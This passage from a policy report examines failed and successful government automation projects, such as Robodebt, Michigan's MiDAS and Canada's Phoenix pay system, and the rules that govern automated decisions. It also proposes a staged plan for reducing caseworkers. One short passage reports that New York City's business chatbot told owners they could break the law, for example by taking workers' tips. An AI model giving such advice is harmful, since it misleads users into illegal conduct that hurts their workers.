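Deception was one reason for the delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, intentionally misled another department while preparing the 2015 proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

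Glenn's investigation concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department held, and LSJ reports that the government used the Ombudsman's findings to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that averaging often gave inaccurate results. An outside reviewer needs direct access to test results and legal advice, because officials' accounts may leave out the worst parts.

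The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750m from 381,000 people. LSJ reports refunds of over A$720m on about 430,000 debts, plus almost A$112m in compensation. The government had hoped to collect more than A$1bn. It had to bring in many temporary and agency workers to answer enquiries because the online part of the scheme had failed.

If Robodebt's 430,000 debts arose at a steady rate, making the January 2017 pause permanent would have prevented about 280,000 of them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the scheme and its aftermath, dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, or about 52 months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments write down the assumptions behind savings of this kind and consult frontline staff while designing new programmes.

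### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, often without human involvement. The agency had reportedly cut about 400 jobs, around a third of its staff, around the time the system arrived. Its press release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) mentions no trial comparing the system's findings with those of trained staff.

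Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. That rate comes from the roughly 20,000 cases that the computer decided alone, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. Staff had some involvement in another 28,000. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. If both rates held for the remaining cases, about two thirds of all the fraud findings were wrong.

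The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but that may be because the computer sent them different cases. If almost half of the findings that involved staff were wrong, their involvement was a poor safeguard.

In this second group, 72% of the reversals happened because the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over three months and concluded that the person was working in weeks when they claimed benefits. This mistake is almost the same as Robodebt's, and it came from people as well as the computer. Replacing the computer with staff who followed the same rule wouldn't have fixed it.

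After the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging, the agency reversed these fraud findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. So some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had accused them all of fraud without knowing which weeks they had worked.

Appeals revealed very few of the mistakes. Only 0.5% of the reversals, or about 34 cases, came after the state's hearing system sent a case back. These figures may exclude people who had already won an appeal, but an agency that relied on appeals to count its errors would still have badly underestimated the number.

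The agency ended automatic fraud findings after 22 months and had trained staff make them again. This was much faster than in Australia, though the reviews of old cases continued for almost two more years. Only 13% of people in the reversed cases were owed a refund, and by May 2017 the agency had paid $722,093, or about $800 each. The state agreed to a $20m settlement with claimants in 2022. The agency's director, Dale (2023), told the state auditor that a replacement system would cost $78m. According to Bridge Michigan, the old system was "designed to operate without human oversight".

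### Indiana's welfare offices

Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM to modernise how it handled applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. People would apply through call centres, the internet and fax machines (Louisville Public Media, 2017) and would no longer depend on a caseworker in their county office. This was outsourcing as much as automation, since call-centre workers still did much of the processing.

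In 2007 Indiana transferred about 1,500 state welfare employees to one of IBM's subcontractors before piloting its new welfare system in 12 counties that October. The following year the state expanded the system to 59 of its 92 counties, despite complaints from the first 12. Applicants reported long waits and lost documents, and the governor cancelled IBM's contract in late 2009.

Counties that still used the old system gave Indiana a comparison group. The state's lawyer, Peter Rusthoven, told the Indiana Supreme Court that these counties performed better than the modernised ones, for which the state had paid IBM $437m (Indiana Public Media, 2019). IBM's lawyer replied that results were improving dramatically and backlogs were coming down.

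IBM's service may have been improving even though the other counties did better. If so, the state may have cancelled it before it reached its best. IBM also argued that the economic downturn and floods had hurt its performance (Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*). The downturn presumably hit the other counties too, so it can't easily explain why they did better. The floods might explain part of the gap if they did more damage in the modernised counties. Nobody can separate these causes with much confidence, because the state didn't choose the counties at random.

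The comparison became an argument in court, but it would have been far more useful after the rollout to the first 12 counties. If the state had set a standard in advance, such as processing applications at least as quickly as the other 80 counties, it could have delayed the expansion until IBM met that standard.

The lawsuits lasted much longer than the service. In 2012 a trial judge wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case" and blamed misguided government policy and corporate ambition (Law360, *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract*, 2012). He found that the state hadn't proved a material breach and brought the total it owed IBM to $52m. The state's Supreme Court reversed him on the breach in 2016, holding that IBM's failures were material when taken together (Justia, *State v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp*). A second judge awarded the state $128m in damages, offset by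 nearly $50m that it still owed IBM (WFYI, 2017). The parties were back before the Supreme Court in 2019, nine years after they first sued each other (David, 2019).

Indiana only partly returned to its old system. According to eWeek, people could again meet someone in a county office, while those who preferred to apply by phone or computer still could. The state could have offered both options from the start.

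### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, the payroll system for Canada's federal employees, is probably the clearest example of a government removing experienced staff before testing the software that would take over their work. It isn't AI, and it doesn't decide anyone's benefits.

The government expected the new system and a central pay office to save a combined C$70m a year. It eliminated about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, who process pay and correct mistakes, and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many of the old advisers didn't move there, so many of the new ones had little experience.

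A pilot with one department would have tested Phoenix in a real setting without affecting anyone's pay. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because the software had major defects and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. Those defects were one of the best reasons to delay the launch. The executives had also removed or postponed more than 100 important functions to stay within budget, without recalculating the savings.

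Even without a pilot, the managers had good evidence that the staffing plan was failing. Each adviser used to handle the pay of 184 employees. The plan assumed that centralisation would raise this to 200 and that Phoenix would then double it to 400. In July 2015, the advisers in Miramichi were handling only about 150 each. At that rate, the office would have needed about 1,230 advisers to serve the 184,000 employees in the 46 centralised departments, roughly as many as the government had eliminated.

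The backlog also grew before the government switched Phoenix on, from about 42,000 pay requests in January 2015 to 95,600 a year later. Some of the increase came from departments moving their files to the new office, but the auditors found that centralisation was already making the backlog worse. The government could have measured the effect of losing the staff separately from the effect of the software, and would have learned that the first part of its plan wasn't working.

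Thirteen days before Phoenix launched, the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one, the payroll equivalent of shadow mode. The executives responsible for Phoenix didn't consider this advice in time. Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found errors in the pay of 30% of employees in April 2016 and 51% a year later. The responsible department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem. By June 2017, the backlog had reached 494,500 requests, and unresolved underpayments and overpayments totalled over C$520m.

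Going back wasn't realistic because the old advisers were gone. Officials finished the contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and it mostly dealt with Phoenix not working at all. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while someone fixed the problem.

Canada's Phoenix pay system is still running more than ten years later. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports 233,653 outstanding transactions in September 2025, two thirds of them over a year old. A replacement called Dayforce may cost more than C$4.2bn, an estimate that excludes some of the cost of moving departments to it.

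CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025) puts spending on Phoenix since 2017 at C$3.5bn or more, equal to 50 years of the promised savings. Any pay system would have required some of that money, so a better measure is the extra cost that Phoenix's problems created for departments, such as hiring more advisers. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* reports C$146.1m for that year alone, about twice the annual saving that had justified the project.

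PIPSC, a union for federal professionals, argues in *Ten years after Phoenix* that the system failed because the government cut expertise before the software was ready. The union has an interest in that conclusion, and missing functions and poor testing would have caused trouble however many advisers there were. But if the government had kept 1,200 experienced people in their posts, it could have corrected many more errors by hand and delayed the launch without making the backlog worse.

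### A debt system, a police list and two recent reversals

Denmark's EFI system collected debts to public authorities, such as unpaid taxes and fines. The tax agency had already cut collection staff, expecting automation to do their work, when it launched the system in 2013 after years of delay. Two years later the government suspended automatic collection because its lawyers found that the system was pursuing debts that had legally expired. The agency then had too few people to collect by hand, and outstanding debts passed 100 billion kroner within a few years, though much of that money would have been hard to collect anyway.

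Chicago's Strategic Subject List was a police list of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in a shooting. It replaced no staff. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied a 2013 pilot with 426 people and found that being on the list didn't make them less likely to be shot but did make them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police replied that they had since improved the algorithm. The pilot's results therefore might not apply to the new version, but nobody had shown that the new version worked. The police extended the scores to hundreds of thousands of people and used them until 2019.

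New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as a pilot open to the public. It replaced no staff. Within six months, journalists found that it was telling businesses they could do illegal things, such as take a share of their workers' tips. The city added warnings and kept it online. Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced soon after taking office in January 2026 that he would shut it down. Calling the chatbot a pilot did little to protect users, because the city had apparently set no error rate at which it would switch the service off.

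US Social Security reversed a change much faster. In March 2025 the agency said that people claiming benefits would have to prove their identity online or at an office instead of by phone. At the time, it was planning to cut about 7,000 of its 57,000 staff. After protests from claimants and their advocates, it dropped most of the plan within a month. It then ran anti-fraud checks on phone claims, and early results reportedly showed only two likely frauds among more than 110,000 claims. The agency had been about to withdraw a service from millions of people to prevent a kind of fraud it hadn't measured, although it wasn't replacing the phone service with AI.

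### A pilot that led to a refusal, and a service that lasted

Unlike most of these governments, Amsterdam tested its model on live cases and compared it with its caseworkers. The model, Smart Check, was built to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. Early versions wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the model until most of the difference was gone. The live test followed in 2023 and lasted three months.

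In the pilot, the bias came back in a different form, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with problems. The city dropped it that year, after spending roughly half a million euros. No caseworkers had left, so the city didn't have to rebuild its staff.

The pilot served its purpose, though the project could be called a failure and some critics had said from the start that the city shouldn't build it. The pilot compared the model with existing staff on real applications, and it measured results for separate groups as well as the average. The officials in charge were also willing to accept a bad result, which is harder when ministers have already promised the savings.

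Automation can also succeed for decades. Since the late 1980s, Denmark's tax agency, which ran EFI, has prepared people's tax returns from data supplied by employers and banks, and most Danes now have to change little or nothing. When the agency audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers in the late 2000s, it found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had reported, but a good deal on income people reported themselves.

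Robodebt also used income data from employers. The Danish system works partly because it uses annual figures to calculate an annual tax, whereas Robodebt used annual figures to decide what someone was owed each fortnight. A Danish taxpayer can also correct the return before it becomes final. The good results of automated tax returns would therefore have provided plenty of evidence about the data, but none about how the department used it in Robodebt.

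The British housing benefit model has also lasted, although its results were well below those of its pilot. It has probably lasted because it only selects which claims council staff should review.

### What the cases have in common

| System | Trial beforehand | What officials measured | People removed | Time until it stopped | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2,600 cases, with staff on the phone | How often a review led to a debt | Compliance officers, from most cases | 38 months after full automation | Over A$720m in refunds and almost A$112m in compensation |
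| MiDAS | None reported | Not reported | Staff, from automatic fraud findings; reportedly 400 posts | 22 months | $20m settlement and $78m replacement |
| Indiana | 12 counties | Performance against the contract | About 1,500 moved to a contractor before the pilot | About two years | $437m paid to IBM, of which the state won back part |
| Phoenix | Cancelled | How many employees each adviser could handle | 1,200 advisers, before launch | Still running | C$3.5bn or more spent since 2017 |
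| Chicago's list | 426 people | Shootings and arrests | None | About six years | Not reported |
| Smart Check | Three months of live applications | Wrong flags, by group, compared with staff | None | Before general use | About €500,000 |

The costs aren't directly comparable because Robodebt's refunds returned money to people who should never have paid it, while much of the spending on Phoenix went on running a payroll. The table also leaves out the harm to people who lost sleep, jobs or homes.

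Before the main launch or expansion, officials in Australia, Indiana and Canada had, or could easily have collected, figures that should have made them stop. These were the 95% of averaged debts that didn't match in Australia, the 80 counties still on the old system in Indiana, and the 150 employees per adviser in Canada. A rule written beforehand about what to do with such results would have helped more than additional cases or a longer pilot.

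Reversals were also faster where staff were still available to take the work back. Michigan returned fraud findings to trained staff as soon as it ended automatic decisions, and Indiana still had county offices that could see applicants. Canada no longer had its old advisers or its old pay system, and it has spent a decade repairing the new one. These are only a handful of cases, and the tasks differ too much to prove that staffing made the difference.

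The table can't show how often automation fails, because the search for cases relied on inquiry documents, which mostly cover failures. If 200 agencies automate a service and ten fail badly, those ten will lead to lawsuits, audits and perhaps a royal commission, while the other 190 may get only a paragraph in an annual report. The automation of Danish tax returns is an unusual success in that economists happened to study the audits.

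Most of these systems also followed fixed rules. A modern language model could read a casual worker's payslips and detect that her shifts stopped in June, which Robodebt's formula could not do. So a minister can't use Michigan's 93% error rate to estimate how often such a model would wrongly accuse someone of fraud. But a better model wouldn't have helped a department that counted debts without checking them, and an AI told to average people's income would have made the same mistake as the formula.

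Canada is now using AI to repair some of the damage. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* sets out a plan to automate 160,000 pay cases with AI by June 2026, so that advisers can concentrate on the complex ones. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a statement to parliament in May, reports that outstanding transactions had fallen by 65% since their peak in January 2018. The department also hired and trained more advisers over that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI.

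## What the rules require before AI decides alone

In many countries, a government planning a scheme like Robodebt today would face rules that didn't exist in 2016. Some require agencies to collect evidence before using AI. Others limit trials, keep a person involved or protect jobs. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
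| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force | Demands testing and an impact assessment, but exempts limited pilots |
| EU AI Act | Rules on real-world tests in force, most rules on high-risk systems due in December 2027 | Limits tests to a year at most, and will demand evidence and human oversight |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Restricts important decisions made without a person |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force | Reserves high-impact decisions to people |
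| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force | Allows most automated decisions, with human review on request |
| New Zealand's social security law | Passed in May 2026 | Allows automated welfare decisions |
| New York State's LOADinG Act | In force | Protects state employees' jobs and duties |

Some of these rules would not have applied to Robodebt, because it used a fixed formula. The American memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but Canada's directive covers them.

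### Evidence before use

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instruction to US federal agencies. Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides benefit claims, looks for benefit fraud, identifies suspects or assesses people for bail, even if a person oversees it.

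Before using such AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects likely real-world results and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers costs, data quality, effects on people's rights, and the expected benefit compared with the existing process. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. If the AI doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

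The comparison with the existing process is the most useful of these requirements when an agency wants to replace staff. But the agency may support its expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it doesn't have to measure the error rate of either the AI or its caseworkers. M-25-21 sets no sample size, trial length or maximum error rate. The hypothetical benefits agency could comply after testing the AI on 500 claims over a month or 40,000 over a year.

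An agency also has to plan a reassessment after any "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change to the AI, or to how an agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Removing the caseworkers who check refusals seems to qualify, since in the earlier example it raised wrongful refusals from 2% to 6%. Going from 5,000 claims to 400,000 probably qualifies too, because the definition includes significant changes of scope. But OMB gives neither example, and an agency could argue that it doesn't need a reassessment because its software hasn't changed.

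Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, published by FedScoop, describes what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier phase. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. That was probably reasonable, since both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not published an update. Six months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS still fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

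Whether an AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August the government's human resources agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A benefits agency could say the same of an AI that only advises caseworkers, even if they nearly always follow its advice, but not of one that decides alone.

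An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks agencies for information about their waivers. FedScoop found hardly any in use. Agencies could be more tempted to use them after job cuts, because an agency that has dismissed its reviewers can truthfully say that it has no one to review the AI's decisions.

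The EU's AI Act will require more once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. It classes a system as high-risk if the system decides who qualifies for public benefits, sets priorities for emergency calls or helps judges apply the law. Developers will have to test these systems, state their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure.

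These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU AI Act's *Article 113* now sets the date at 2 December 2027. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

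Public authorities have longer to comply for AI systems they already use, until August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The extra time ends early if the system's design changes significantly. An agency that starts using its AI in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply than one that waits until January 2028.

Britain's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which supplements the Treasury's Magenta Book on evaluation, gives more help with method. Before choosing a randomised trial, evaluators should ask whether they can define the people affected and the outcomes, how stable the AI will be over time, and how many cases they are likely to get. They should also record exactly how staff do the work before the AI is introduced.

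If a random draw isn't possible, an agency can use a cut-off. For example, AI could decide claims worth up to £100 a week and caseworkers the rest. The agency would then compare claims just below £100 with those just above, which should otherwise be very similar. The comparison would show little about claims far from the cut-off, such as those worth £300 a week.

The guidance recommends quick evaluations during the first rollout and regular ones afterwards to measure longer-term effects. That works for a tool an agency can switch off, but if the agency has already closed 450 posts, an evaluation after full rollout comes too late to inform that decision. The guidance also lets evaluators choose the number of cases, and it doesn't stop a minister from closing posts without an evaluation.

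### How long a pilot can stay a pilot

American pilots are exempt from the practices for high-impact AI if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, people can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency follows the usual practices where practicable.

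Some exemption makes sense, because an agency can't get evidence from real cases without trying AI on some. But OMB doesn't define "limited", so the benefits agency could let AI decide 40,000 claims a year, a tenth of its work, and call it a pilot for as long as its chief AI officer agreed. A person wrongly refused housing assistance loses just as much if the refusal happens in a pilot. The exemption may matter as much as the rule, since most AI uses in the government's latest inventory were still in pilot or pre-deployment phases, according to FedScoop.

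The EU AI Act covers tests in real-world conditions, although it exempts most research and testing until a system is on the market or in use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way. These conditions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

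The developer must get a national supervisory authority to approve its test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the developer may extend it once, by up to another six months, if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

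A year is long enough for a full cycle of benefit claims, since the last seven months of the 19-month trial described earlier were only for waiting on appeals. The agency could probably stop using the AI after a year and keep tracking the appeals, as long as its approved plan covered this.

Consent is a bigger problem, because it limits the results to volunteers. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved. In practice, this suggests testing in shadow mode. The police must also delete the personal data afterwards, so they could keep the cases to test the next version of the AI only if they first removed everything that identified people.

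Because of the postponement, an agency that is careful enough to test high-risk AI on real claims first has more paperwork than one that puts the same AI straight into use. Testing now requires an approved plan and consent, but most of the high-risk rules won't apply to direct use until at least December 2027. The GDPR and national law still apply to both agencies.

### When a person has to be involved

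Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An exception applies if EU or national law authorises such decisions and includes suitable safeguards. An agency therefore needs such a law before it can let AI decide benefit claims alone, even if a pilot went well.

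Adding a person who only signs the letters may not be enough to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, a benefits agency whose caseworkers approve almost everything the AI recommends could be breaking Article 22 even if it has cut no jobs.

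Once the AI Act's rule on human oversight takes effect, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they should know that people tend to trust machines too much. In most cases the Act doesn't require them to read every decision, so sampled checks could be enough.

Canada decides where a person is needed based on how much harm a decision could do. Federal departments fill in a questionnaire that gives each system a score and one of four impact levels.

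| Impact level | Likely effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | AI alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | AI alone |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

This division of work is sensible because it gives AI more freedom where an agency can undo its mistakes. But the level is based on answers to a questionnaire, not on test results. A department can lower a system's score by taking enough precautions, such as consulting people and planning checks for bias. Suppose a system scores 55%, just inside level III. If the department reports enough precautions, the 15% reduction would bring the score below 50% and into level II, where AI may decide alone. A system with the same initial score and half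 as many errors, but too few precautions to earn the reduction, would stay at level III.

Britain used to have a rule much like Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions without a person. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, so AI could more easily decide a claim for housing costs than one for disability benefit.

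Offering human review on request moves the human check from before the decision to after it. This is concerning because appeals revealed so few of the mistakes in Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings. If the benefits agency's AI wrongly refused 24,000 people a year and 2% of them asked for a human review, about the share who appealed in the Robodebt pilot, a reviewer who made no mistakes would correct only 480 of those decisions.

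New Zealand's Social Security Modernisation Bill went through parliament at the end of May 2026 under urgency, which shortens scrutiny. The PSA, a union that opposes the government's job cuts, says the bill makes it possible to automate decisions on welfare benefits. Claimants have long been able to ask a committee to review a benefit decision and then appeal to an independent authority. These safeguards help people who know that something went wrong, but neither requires the ministry to show beforehand that its AI decides as well as staff.

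The union prefers the approach of the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, which recommends that AI support but not replace human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights. That would protect claimants from an unsupervised AI, but it would also rule out replacement where an AI had proved better than people, even people with AI advice.

A rule that requires a human in the loop depends on the agency having staff for that role. At an event in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would instead give AI agents few privileges and monitor them continuously. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event still wanted people in the loop.

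Rojas was talking about AI tools in general, and his precautions are reasonable for software that patches servers. They don't help much with benefit decisions. Restricting an AI's network access limits what else it can do, but the letters it is supposed to send can still be wrong.

### Courts and police

M-25-21 applies to federal executive agencies, so it covers the FBI but not a county court or a city police force. State law and court rulings govern those. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not treat it as the deciding factor.

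France's data protection law has one of the clearest rules in Europe. It prohibits courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. The AI Act's preamble goes further and says that final decision-making in court must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides how judges read the law and doesn't create a duty on its own. Some countries' constitutions set a stronger barrier. Germany's, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges.

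No pilot result could satisfy a rule like Germany's. Even if an AI ruled on unpaid invoices more accurately than any judge, the country would still have to decide whether its constitution allowed an AI to act as a judge, and perhaps amend the constitution. But the rule doesn't guarantee that each case gets much attention, because a judge who signs 50 AI-written rulings in an afternoon still formally decides every case.

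Since February 2025, police in the EU have been banned from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. They may still use AI to support an officer's own assessment if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. When the high-risk rules start, two people will normally have to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Few other parts of the Act require a specific number of people.

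Police also get exceptions that benefits agencies don't. Britain's 2025 Act lets a force make some automated decisions without telling the person affected, for example to avoid harming an investigation, but someone at the force has to reconsider each decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A force that uses this exception still needs enough staff to reconsider those decisions.

### Protecting the posts themselves

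Most of these rules concern decisions, and an agency could comply with all of them while dismissing most of its staff. New York State's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024 and amended early in 2025, protects staff directly. State agencies may not use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their jobs, hours or pay, or that transfers their existing duties to a machine. The Act also preserves employees' rights under collective agreements.

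This rule gives caseworkers strong protection and would have prevented job cuts like the 400 reported in Michigan, if those had resulted from the software. It also keeps experienced people available if the AI fails. But it applies however good the evidence is. Even if an AI wrongly refused 1% of claims and caseworkers wrongly refused 4%, a New York agency couldn't give the AI the caseworkers' duties, although it could let them use it as a tool.

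It may be hard to tell whether a job is protected or its loss is an ordinary budget cut. An agency could leave posts empty as people retire and attribute this to a hiring freeze rather than AI. New Zealand's planned cuts would raise the same problem, since ministers can reduce the headcount first and bring in the AI later.

A legislature that wanted to protect the service more than the jobs could allow an agency to close posts only after it had met a published standard. Staff would know what the AI had to achieve, and the agency could eventually save the money. Unions would reasonably worry about who set the standard.

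### California's permits for driverless cars

California approves driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, another for testing them without one, and a third for general use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Companies must report collisions within ten days and, while testing, report each year how often the car or its driver ended autonomous control.

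In 2025 the DMV proposed adding minimum test distances. A company would have to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 before general use. Heavy trucks would have to cover 500,000 miles at each stage.

These distances are too short to prove that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly one crash reported to the police every 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, a car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash as often as once every 17,000 miles, about 30 times the human rate. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill people no more often. The proposed minimum is better understood as a way to keep out companies with hardly any experience.

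Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the permit system's hardest test. By the summer of 2023 its cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, and that August the state let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

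The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, saying Cruise hadn't initially shown officials the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played them the full video. An outside law firm later found that Cruise had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

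A 50,000-mile minimum would not have prevented the Cruise crash, since the company had already driven many times that distance. The crash involved an unusual sequence of events that the cars' earlier driving hadn't revealed. Reporting also worked badly, because the regulator depended on Cruise to explain what the company's own video showed. Australia's Ombudsman had a similar problem with Robodebt.

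Suspension worked far better for Cruise's driverless cars, which California took off the road in about three weeks, than for Robodebt, which took 38 months to stop. California's DMV didn't run the robotaxis and had no savings of its own to defend. Cruise could also go back to testing with safety drivers, and its passengers could take a bus or a taxi. Benefit claimants have no other agency to go to, and an agency with no caseworkers can't go back to having them check every refusal.

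### Whether public services could have numbers too

The best argument for fixed numbers is that officials under pressure can explain away almost anything else. No rule obliged Australia's welfare department to stop when 95% of averaged debts failed its own test. If a law had capped that share at 20%, the department would have had to break the law openly or ask parliament to change it in order to continue. Companies selling AI would also know in advance what they had to prove.

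Requiring the same number of pilot claims from every service would be a mistake, however. The 38,000 claims that the invented agency needs to test a half-point margin are about five weeks of its national workload, but a small service with 5,000 claims a year would need more than seven years. If AI made fewer mistakes there, claimants would spend those years with the worse service. A fixed maximum error rate has the same problem, since a 5% rate that greatly improves one service might do serious harm in another.

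Agencies could also reach a required number of decisions by choosing easy cases, just as a car company could drive its miles on empty roads in good weather. A wrongful refusal is harder to spot than a crash, so if a law required 38,000 decisions but no re-examination, the total would mostly measure how many cases the AI had handled.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by fixing the procedure and leaving most of the numbers to each service. Before starting a pilot, an agency would publish its margin, number of cases and end date, and an outside body would have to approve them. The EU already requires an approved plan for real-world tests. The outside body is the weak point, because it needs people who can judge a sample size and enough independence to reject a plan that a minister likes. Under the EU's rules, a plan can be approved by default if the authority is too busy to answer.

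Nearly every large service could still use the same minimum sample of decisions for experienced staff to reinvestigate before AI may act alone. With 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, an agency could measure a 4% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. That isn't precise enough to show that an AI's error rate is within half a point of its caseworkers' rate. But in Michigan, where 93% of the reviewed automatic fraud findings were wrong, checking the first 20 files would have given the agency enough reason to stop the launch.

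## Withdrawing staff in stages and keeping a way back

Even with a published standard and an outside body to approve it, the benefits agency still has to decide how many caseworkers can leave at each stage, and who would take the work back if the AI failed two years later. It should begin with changes it can undo in a day, such as letting the AI send some letters, and leave redundancies until last.

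### A plan for the benefits agency

The table sets out five stages separated by **gates**. The agency may pass a gate only if it meets conditions it wrote down beforehand. All the numbers are illustrative. They follow from the agency's 400,000 claims a year, its caseworkers' 4% rate of wrongful refusals and its half-point margin, and assume that the agency refuses a quarter of claims.

| Stage | What the AI may do | Claims it decides alone | Caseworkers kept | Minimum time | Gate to the next stage | Who signs |
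|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | Record decisions that have no effect | None | 500 | 3 months | On 10,000 claims, no more than half a point worse than staff | Head of casework |
| 2. Approval | Prepare 10% of decisions for caseworkers to approve | None | 500 | 3 months | Caseworkers catch more than half of 300 planted mistakes | Chief executive |
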